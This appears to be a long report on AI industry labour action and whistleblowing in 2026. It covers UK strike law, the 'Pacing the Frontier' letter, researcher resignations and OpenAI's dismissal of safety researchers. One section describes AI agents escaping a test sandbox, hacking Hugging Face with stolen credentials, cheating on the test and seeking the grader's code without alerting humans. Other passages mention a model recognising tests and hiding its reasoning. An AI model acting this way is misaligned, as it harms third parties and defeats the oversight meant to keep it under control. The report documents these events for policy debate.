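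An engineer told to adapt Gemini for a classified network has a good argument that the dispute concerns her own duties, but the argument is much weaker for a colleague who designs proteins and objects to the same contract. The organisers have also said publicly that they intend to make Google give up its military contracts, and the company's lawyers would certainly quote this as evidence that the dispute was mainly about Google's customers.

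Disputes about events abroad qualify only if the outcome is also likely to affect the strikers themselves in one of the listed ways. The war in Gaza does not change the pay or duties of most people at DeepMind. A decision in California to assign London staff to Pentagon work would change their duties, so a strike against it would have a better chance of protection.

The safest reason for a research strike would probably be union recognition, because it is on the list of lawful grounds. Staff could stop improving Gemini until Google agreed to bargain with the unions, without mentioning the Pentagon. A union can call a strike before it is recognised. But if the strike succeeded, the talks would cover only pay, hours and holidays unless Google agreed to discuss more.

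### Ballots, pay and secondary action

Before a research strike, the union would have to hold a secret ballot of the members it planned to ask to take part. The ballot paper must have separate questions on a strike and on action short of a strike. A research strike looks like action short of a strike, because people stay at work, but a careful union would ask both questions in case a court disagreed. The union must then give Google ten days' notice of the action. A vote in favour is now valid for 12 months. The 2025 Act also provides for abolishing the rule that at least half of the eligible members must vote.

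If the union follows these rules in a trade dispute, Google cannot fairly dismiss anyone for taking part in industrial action. TechRadar's *Meta is finally letting its UK staff join a union* (2026) lists further protection for participants among the reforms due on 30 October 2026. But if a court finds no trade dispute, it can order the union to call off the action, and a large union can owe up to £1 million in damages.

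Strikers could also lose more pay than they expect. In 1989 the Court of Appeal allowed a London council to pay nothing to a housing officer who had done all his work except answering councillors' enquiries. The council had warned him that it would not accept part of the job. If Google took the same position, research strikers could work full weeks without pay. Many could afford this for a while, and the union could help the rest from a strike fund.

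DeepMind staff could not lawfully strike to support people at OpenAI or Anthropic, because British law does not protect secondary action. The ban can apply even within Google, since the law treats each company in a group as a separate employer. A London strike to support Californian staff in a dispute with Google's American company would therefore be secondary action. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the ban in 2014, in a case brought by a British transport union. To strike lawfully, the London staff would need a dispute with their own employer, although two unions could have disputes at the same time.

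### A right to refuse on moral grounds

British law gives few people a right to refuse work they think is wrong. Doctors and nurses may decline to take part in abortions, but no similar rule covers engineers. An employee who disobeys a lawful and reasonable instruction breaks her contract and can lose her job. She may refuse to break the law herself, but to refuse work on a military project on that ground, she would have to show that her own task was illegal. This is very difficult for someone improving a general model far from where the military uses it.

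Equality law might help a few people. Pacifism can count as a protected philosophical belief, so a pacifist could argue that Google has to justify giving her military work when a colleague could easily do it. Someone who only objects to one contract would have a harder case, because tribunals distinguish beliefs from opinions.

For most staff, then, the right would have to come from an agreement with Google. The organisers want to be able to withdraw from work on technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. Such a right would be simple to apply to a project with one military customer, but a researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning improves it for both hospitals and armies. Most researchers would never use a right that covered only work for a named customer. But a right covering everything a military might eventually use would let them decline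 almost their whole job, and Google would not agree to that.

A joint committee of staff and managers could settle such arguments in advance by keeping a list of projects that anyone may decline, much as seafarers' unions and employers designate warlike waters. But the committee would struggle with classified work, because most of its members would not be allowed to know what the projects were.

### What colleagues in California could do

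Google's American staff can lawfully help by giving to a strike fund, signing statements and holding rallies in their own time. They can organise this through the Alphabet Workers Union, but IT Pro's *Google and Alphabet workers agree to unionize* describes it as a members-only union that does not seek bargaining rights.

US federal law protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", and since 1978 the Supreme Court has read this to include helping workers at other companies. It is less clear whether the protection covers helping colleagues employed abroad, or a dispute about a military customer. Even if a full sympathy strike were protected, Google could permanently replace the strikers.

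Californian researchers could help most by refusing to run the experiments their London colleagues had stopped. This is also one of the riskiest options, because it would usually be an unprotected partial strike. A complete walkout might be safer, but they would have to give up much more than their London colleagues were.

A political motive would not make a secondary boycott lawful in the United States either. In 1980 the American dockers' union told its members not to handle Soviet cargo, in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that this was an illegal secondary boycott, even though the union wanted nothing from the importers or the shipping companies. The same rule would apply to a union that asked staff at an independent data-centre company to stop serving Google because of Gaza.

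Google's European staff have a formal way to meet across borders. UNI Europa's *Google European Works Council* describes an agreement for a council of employee representatives from countries including Britain and Switzerland, although neither is in the EU. Such councils receive information and give opinions on decisions that affect several countries. They cannot call a strike, but representatives from London and Zurich could use the council to check whether managers had told them the same thing.

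### Google's agreement with Prospect

Google has been more accommodating towards another union, Prospect, which represents many engineers and other specialists. On 2 November 2026 it agreed to let Prospect recruit in its British offices and contact staff online. Kelly (2026), in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, writes that the deal covers employees across Britain. But it excludes DeepMind, where a separate arrangement is expected, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, which relays a Guardian report.

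The agreement came three days after unions gained a legal right of access to workplaces. Employers that keep refusing access can be fined up to £500,000 (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). That is a trivial sum for Google, but the company could expect bad publicity if it fought the new law, so the deal is weak evidence that it has changed its mind about unions. Google said the agreement built on its work with internal groups of employee representatives.

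Prospect hopes to use access to recruit enough members to seek recognition and a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. Access alone gives it no right to bargain. Lewis Silkin's *Will the Employment Rights Act mean a new dawn for trade unions* (2026) suggests that unions may use access to get established in new businesses. The CWU and Unite could gain from similar access at DeepMind, since they need to reach people who have never thought of joining a union. Prospect's success elsewhere in Google might strengthen the case for a single bargaining unit, in which DeepMind's staff would be a minority.

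### Staff who oppose the union

Google says it has listened to staff who oppose the union as well as those who want it, but the opponents have said very little in public. Some of their likely worries appear in the questions Unite set out to answer for Google staff. These questions include whether everyone in a role would get the same pay, whether colleagues would expect them to strike, how the unions are connected to political parties, and whether bargaining over pay, hours and holidays is too limited to be worthwhile.

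These doubts are reasonable. A researcher who negotiates her own salary may see little benefit in collective bargaining, and someone who supports Google's defence work has a reason not to strengthen a campaign against it. At Rockstar, about 70% of the staff voted no, and management attributed the result to support for "direct relationships" between staff and the company. Management has an interest in that explanation, but the size of the vote shows that opposition among staff was widespread.

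A ballot at DeepMind would be a poor measure of opinion on military work. Someone who wants longer holidays could vote for the unions without caring who buys Gemini. Someone who hates the Pentagon contract could still vote against the unions because the law does not require Google to discuss the contract. If the unions win, Google can point this out whenever the unions claim to speak for the whole office about the military.

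## The Pacing the Frontier letter and the resignations of September 2026

Staff at rival AI companies also acted together over the speed of AI development. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 of them, including Anthropic's chief executive, signed a letter asking the US government to prepare ways to slow that development. They needed no union or ballot to do this. Six weeks after the letter appeared, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and other researchers soon criticised the industry under their own names.

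### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision, had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

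The incident looked worse after METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated it at OpenAI's invitation. WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) summarises their findings. More than 1,000 agents had escaped over several months, and about 700 had followed one agent into the attack on Hugging Face. They had already found a way to cheat on the test, and most wanted the grading software's code. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did.

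Many AI researchers were already worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. If each generation arrives faster than the last, people have less time to check whether it does what they intended. OpenAI's agents had gone badly wrong while people were still doing much of the work of building AI systems.

### What the signatories asked for

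*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* credits two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, with helping to organise it. The letter's signatories warn that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

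They did not describe these tools. An agreement to slow down would need some measure of how fast each company was progressing and a way for outsiders to check it. But on *ModelTalk*, an AI podcast from ChinaTalk, the writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause" as a goal.

The letter asked only for preparation, but news reports often made the request sound more urgent. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, told CNN's audience that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for it.

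Some signatories already wanted to slow down. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment published with the letter that going slower would give the world "much-needed time". The careful wording let him and Ball sign the same text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), thinks this was why so many people signed. Nobody had to believe a slowdown was due yet or accept a particular view of how dangerous AI is. But the broad wording also made the request easy to satisfy. The US government could have met it by paying for some research, and the companies did not have to do anything.

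### Who signed

The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later, and the total was 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, counted the signatories from three companies on the first evening and compared the counts with the companies' employee numbers on LinkedIn.

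| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | about 4% |

These shares are rough because the staff counts come from LinkedIn, not payroll records. The Google staff figure also appears to cover only DeepMind, while some signatories may work elsewhere in Google. Senior people were much more likely to sign than the average suggests. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was missing from the signatories' employers in the first days, but Fist and Khan later found signatories at every US frontier company.

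The published list gives signatories' employers but not their countries. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* mentions staff from the French company Mistral, so at least one employer was not American. Many foreigners also work for the American companies. One of them, Christian Ryan of Anthropic, said he saw an effort backed by the United States as "existential" for the free world. Foreign employees usually cannot vote in American elections, so a public letter is one of the few ways they can ask the American government for anything. News reports mention no signatories from Chinese companies, which any international agreement would have to include.

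### Why executives could sign

Dario Amodei and four of his Anthropic co-founders signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also officially endorsed it. Their leaders could easily support it because it asked the government to act, and no company had to delay a model or give up a customer.

The companies also had reasons to want what the letter asked for. If the government made every company slow down, none would fall behind its American rivals by being careful. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break antitrust law, a worry that two people described to the New York Times in an article republished by The Irish Times. The government was already interfering in less predictable ways. Nolan reports that officials had suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of a model.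 The companies may have preferred agreed rules to more interference of this kind.

The executives' support strengthened the letter as a petition to Washington, since officials could not dismiss it as the complaint of a few unhappy engineers. It also made signing safer for junior staff, because an Anthropic engineer who signed in July was agreeing with the chief executive. Many who signed April's letter to Sundar Pichai, by contrast, had stayed anonymous.

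However, the letter put little pressure on employers. The signatories did not threaten to withhold anything, and managers who had signed the same text had nothing to concede. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further in his comment, asking companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved. If the letter itself had demanded this by a fixed date, staff could have held their employers to it, though fewer executives might have signed.

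### Jacob Coxon resigns

Over the next few weeks staff became more worried. According to NDTV, OpenAI launched Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September after admitting that such systems were becoming harder to control and monitor. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers had told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe. The model recognised that it was being tested in about half the tests, so its good behaviour in those tests was weak evidence that it was safe.

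Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September in a series of posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that people building AI believed it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". He told NPR that AI was improving very quickly and that nobody yet knew how to control it safely. He also thought that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more likely.

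His colleagues had been saying similar things in private. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote, according to The Irish Times. Others soon spoke under their own names. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele and Leo Gao at OpenAI called for a slowdown, and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. All four still worked in the industry they were criticising. OpenAI dismissed staff the following month.

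Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned, also criticised the companies. Singh reports that he accused them of "underinvesting in safety" and planned to evaluate AI from outside (*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, 2026).

Coxon probably made it easier for the others to speak. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, an NGO that lobbies for regulation, told the New York Times that researchers had long feared seeming too alarmist. Once one insider had spoken out and millions of people were listening, the next was less likely to seem eccentric. Staff also used the attention to press their own companies. Six of the dozen employees who spoke to the newspaper said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development. A former OpenAI employee announced a new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff.

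### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei published an essay on 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. He did not propose to stop training models. He set out three steps:

- Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's. They would check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
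- Companies in democratic countries would agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking compliance.

Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He also said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until 2027, citing safety. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the effort.

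Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed, arguing that each company should set its own pace because it would be liable for any harm its models caused. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter, but his signature did not commit the company. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also rejected a pause, arguing that progress depends on more powerful systems. President Donald Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and said that a slowdown would help only China. His opposition mattered more than the executives' support because the July letter had asked his government to act.

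### What the companies had done by December

OpenAI had already paused model training in the summer. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced the pause. Rodriguez says the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, and attributes this to the discovery that Astra was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI released Astra in September.

After Amodei's essay, both companies gave outside evaluators access, but less than he had promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz attributes the gap to the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report, which shows that an evaluator can learn something important and still be unable to tell anyone.

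On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable, and hold back the general release of some models until it had better filters against misuse.

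Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, planned to move more than 100 others, and had fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei presented all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The six-week delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay.

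The 14-day wait could do more if Anthropic kept to it for every new model. In Lifland's median forecast, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so their result is not independent confirmation. They explain that during the wait researchers would use the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

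Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may be substantial for Anthropic's market position even if the forecast is right about danger. A company can lose much of its lead without making the world much safer, because its rivals keep working.

### Did staff pressure produce these steps?

Staff could plausibly take some credit for the companies' responses. Coxon resigned on Tuesday, employees spent the week asking executives for a pause, and Amodei published his essay on Saturday. At an employee meeting that week, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Anthropic, which had by far the largest share of signatories in July, had also announced the most measures by December.

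But the July figures are poor evidence of pressure from staff. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, and its chief executive had signed the letter himself, so a high share of signatures may show that staff and managers agreed. In June, before the letter appeared, the company had also published research on the need for ways to pace AI development and promised to slow down if every rival did the same.

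The security incidents explain more. Amodei said he changed his mind because of the growing speed of AI progress and the attack on Hugging Face, and he did not list pressure from staff. His account does not settle the matter, because an executive would rather seem persuaded than pressured. Still, the attack clearly explains OpenAI's training pause better than staff pressure does, because Altman was describing the pause in July, long before Coxon resigned. The attack also influenced the staff. Coxon said it had increased his fears, and after OpenAI disclosed it, many of his colleagues began meeting to discuss what to do.

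Public opinion had been turning against the companies too. Rodriguez cites a finding that two-thirds of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Jasmine Sun, a writer on the ModelTalk podcast, thinks that anger about data centres merged with fear of runaway agents. By 12 September, more than 15 states were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. But it is hard to separate staff opinion from public opinion, because many people first heard these fears from Coxon. He added little technical information, but he was a researcher who had left the industry's two leading companies, so the public was more likely to believe him than a campaigner who had never worked at either.

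The companies' own interests may best explain why the steps were so small. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares, so they needed to look responsible and keep growing. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, then raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November. The measures it chose cost much less than a pause in research would have. OpenAI's decision to postpone its share sale fits this explanation less well, although NDTV reported that the company was considering raising private money at double its previous valuation.

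The incident at Hugging Face probably made the companies willing to discuss a slowdown, and Coxon and his colleagues probably led them to do so publicly that week. There is much less evidence that staff caused the training delay Anthropic disclosed in October. No employee is known to have asked for that measure or refused work to get it.

Staff may also have influenced companies without protest, through recruitment. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. According to him, those companies then become more interested in the practice. This pressure works only while companies compete for the same few people.

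### The walkout, the lawsuit and the statement on Anthropic

NGOs quickly used the staff's statements in their campaigns. The campaign group Irreplaceable called on Americans to walk out on 20 October and demand that the government "Freeze AI Now". Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page lists 18 partner organisations, including the union National Nurses United, the environmental group Sunrise Movement and the consumer group Public Citizen. The page also includes quotations from Coxon, Hubinger and Gao alongside others from Amodei and Altman, under the heading "In their own words".

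The quotations gave the campaign an authority its organisers lacked, since nobody could accuse Anthropic's own researchers of knowing nothing about AI. They also obscured a disagreement, because the campaign was using Amodei's words to support a demand he opposes. He wants AI development to continue more slowly and has called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". People who left work to join the walkout took a risk, because American law gives little protection to a strike over a political demand that the employer cannot grant.

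The campaign moved to the courts on 12 November, when Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, and cited company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A company cannot easily dispute in court what its own chief executive wrote. But a judge would still have to decide that a law on business practices allows a court to stop a whole line of research, which is a much larger step than accepting the warnings as sincere.

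The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". It appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) explains the argument that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised Anthropic's decision in February to drop promises to pause on its own. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The statement made it harder for Anthropic to use its reputation for safety as a selling point, but did not prevent a record share sale.

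### Self-serving warnings

Some critics think the companies' warnings are mainly good for business. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to obtain rules that protect it from competitors. Albergotti (2025) reported the accusation in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* but thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere.

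Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's blog post, makes a more specific case against the training delay. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or would see training begin. The company also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. In its October prospectus, it had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, which it described as a business risk. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei presented the delay as an example of responsible conduct.

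This is a strong argument for outside checks, but it does not show that the delay was fake. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors might have seen the delay as good publicity, but a large index provider was also adding the shares that day, and many funds had to buy them.

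The charge also applies better to executives than to Coxon. He accused Anthropic of recklessness ten weeks before it sold shares, which is unlikely to have been marketing. Hubinger's position is more complicated, since he kept working for a company whose product he thought might kill everyone. He may believe he can do more good inside the company, but critics can fairly ask what would make him leave.

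Other critics accept the warnings but think the response is too weak. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

### The fear of a lead for China

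Many investors share Trump's objection that a slowdown would help China. If American companies held back and Chinese ones did not, people whom American staff and voters cannot influence might build the most dangerous systems later. Amodei shares part of this fear and gives it as a reason not to pause.

ChinaTalk examined two ways of slowing down and found that American companies are in less danger of losing their lead to Chinese ones than many people think. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. Limits on how much computing power they could use for research would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer safety tests before a release would shrink it less, because they would delay Chinese developers too. These estimates depend on American companies keeping their advantage in chips and preventing Chinese companies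 from copying their models, neither of which is certain.

Chinese state media made the opposite complaint. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that the Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep it out of global rule-making. The complaint has some basis, because Amodei wants stricter controls on chip exports and on Chinese access to foreign data centres. The staff who signed in July had asked for an international effort, but both the government they asked and the company leaders who supported them regarded China chiefly as a competitor.

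## The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026 and whistleblower protection

Most of the staff who spoke out in September 2026 gave opinions about AI and disclosed no company secrets. In the week of 28 September, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The researchers believe OpenAI punished them for raising safety concerns and working with outside experts, which the company denies. Whether the law protects someone in the industry who reports a danger depends on where they work and whom they tell.

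### How the dismissals happened

All three worked on keeping AI systems under human control. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper on "chain of thought", the working notes a model writes before it answers. These notes are one of the few ways people can see what a model is planning. During the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator.

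In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies discussed new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt these designs. Balesni helped write a similar one inside OpenAI. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got permission to talk to Greenblatt and sent him a version without company secrets. Korbak was also in touch with Greenblatt, because METR had hired him to help read the agents' logs.

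On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI started looking for the source. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to disappear. The report says that a week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

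### The two accounts

The researchers say they were given different reasons. Korbak was told, without details or anything in writing, that he had communicated with METR in the wrong way. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). Balesni was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.

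Wang was told that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI had once given her access for her work and ignored her request to remove it. She also says she reported herself after opening a sensitive message by mistake. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. On 9 October, OpenAI said the researchers' public letter had left out "a significant breach of trust", which it did not describe. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not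 an approved app but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

In their letter, published the day before, the researchers wrote that they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to admit outside auditors as it had promised, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, let its safety staff keep talking openly to other researchers, and set clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it.

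### What remains unknown

OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers allegedly mishandled or who received it. Wang's case is especially unclear, because the spokeswoman later said that the company had no problem with her access to the email account, and OpenAI has not explained what it did object to. Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but it is unclear whether other employees used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs.

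The deleted messages make both accounts harder to check. They may have contained nothing secret, but the researchers can no longer prove that by showing them. OpenAI may also be keeping quiet about former employees because of privacy or legal risk. Many outsiders believed the researchers because of how OpenAI had treated earlier critics. That history justifies asking for evidence, but it doesn't show what happened in this case.

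*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, why it justified dismissal and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, but a letter from individual members cannot compel an answer, and no answer appeared to have become public by early December.

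The lawmakers also pointed out that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, which cites the New York Times, executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. If so, the employees used the internal route that companies recommend, and it failed.

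The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. That had not happened by late October, when OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood staff had worked inside the company in a pilot project. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

### The case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A new model design may be worth billions of dollars to a rival and can fit in a short message. Other information, such as instructions for removing a model's safeguards, is dangerous in itself. An employee who sees only part of the evidence may also raise an alarm about a problem that colleagues have already fixed.

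Evaluators depend on confidentiality too. A company that expects an evaluator's contacts to lead to press leaks will admit fewer evaluators and show them less. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic tells staff to share information with METR's people but excludes some categories, including model designs, because of the risk of leaks. If OpenAI's staff did pass a design to an outsider without permission, dismissing them would be understandable, even if they meant well.

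But an employee can usually warn about a danger without explaining how to build the model. She might report that a new model hides its reasoning in a fifth of tests and leave out the design that causes this. This is harder when the design itself is the danger, as Balesni and Korbak thought it might be. With a written rule, OpenAI could have shown exactly what they broke, and they would have known what to avoid.

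### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

OpenAI's reputation for silencing critics dates mainly from 2024, when its exit agreements contained a non-disparagement clause, which forbids current or former employees to criticise the company. Leavers who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

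After journalists revealed the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's equity and released most former staff from the clause. Altman said he was embarrassed by the policy. The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* (2024) reports that in posts on X that summer, OpenAI also mentioned revising contracts that restricted former employees.

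In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement clauses and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after those routes failed.

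The letter probably helped persuade legislators, and California and Congress both took up bills on AI whistleblowers the following year. It did much less to settle what staff may tell independent organisations, and OpenAI and its researchers were still arguing about this two years later.

Retaliation also remained difficult to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position can prove the employer's real reason.

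### DeepMind's lifelong clause

When Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind, she published her employment contract. Steinhorn reports that it forbids researchers to share negative opinions about DeepMind for life. Liguori looked for similar terms at other frontier companies and found none as restrictive. DeepMind was reportedly looking into amending the clause for people who had already signed it. This suggests that bad publicity is effective against these clauses at Google, as it was at OpenAI.

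Under British law, no contract can prevent a disclosure that whistleblower law protects. If Liguori knew of a danger to someone's safety and told the right person, the clause could not be used against her. But she would have no such protection for saying that Google should not sell to armies, because that is an opinion about a lawful business. Most of what staff want to say in a petition or a newspaper interview is opinion of this kind. Even a clause that a court would refuse to enforce can silence people who cannot afford to challenge it in court.

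### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

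All employees of such a company may report a violation of law, including a breach of SB 53. For example, they can report that their employer has ignored its published safety plan or made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. "Covered employees", whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. It is unclear whether this group includes most technical staff or only a small safety team. The law leaves out contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed the group it protects.

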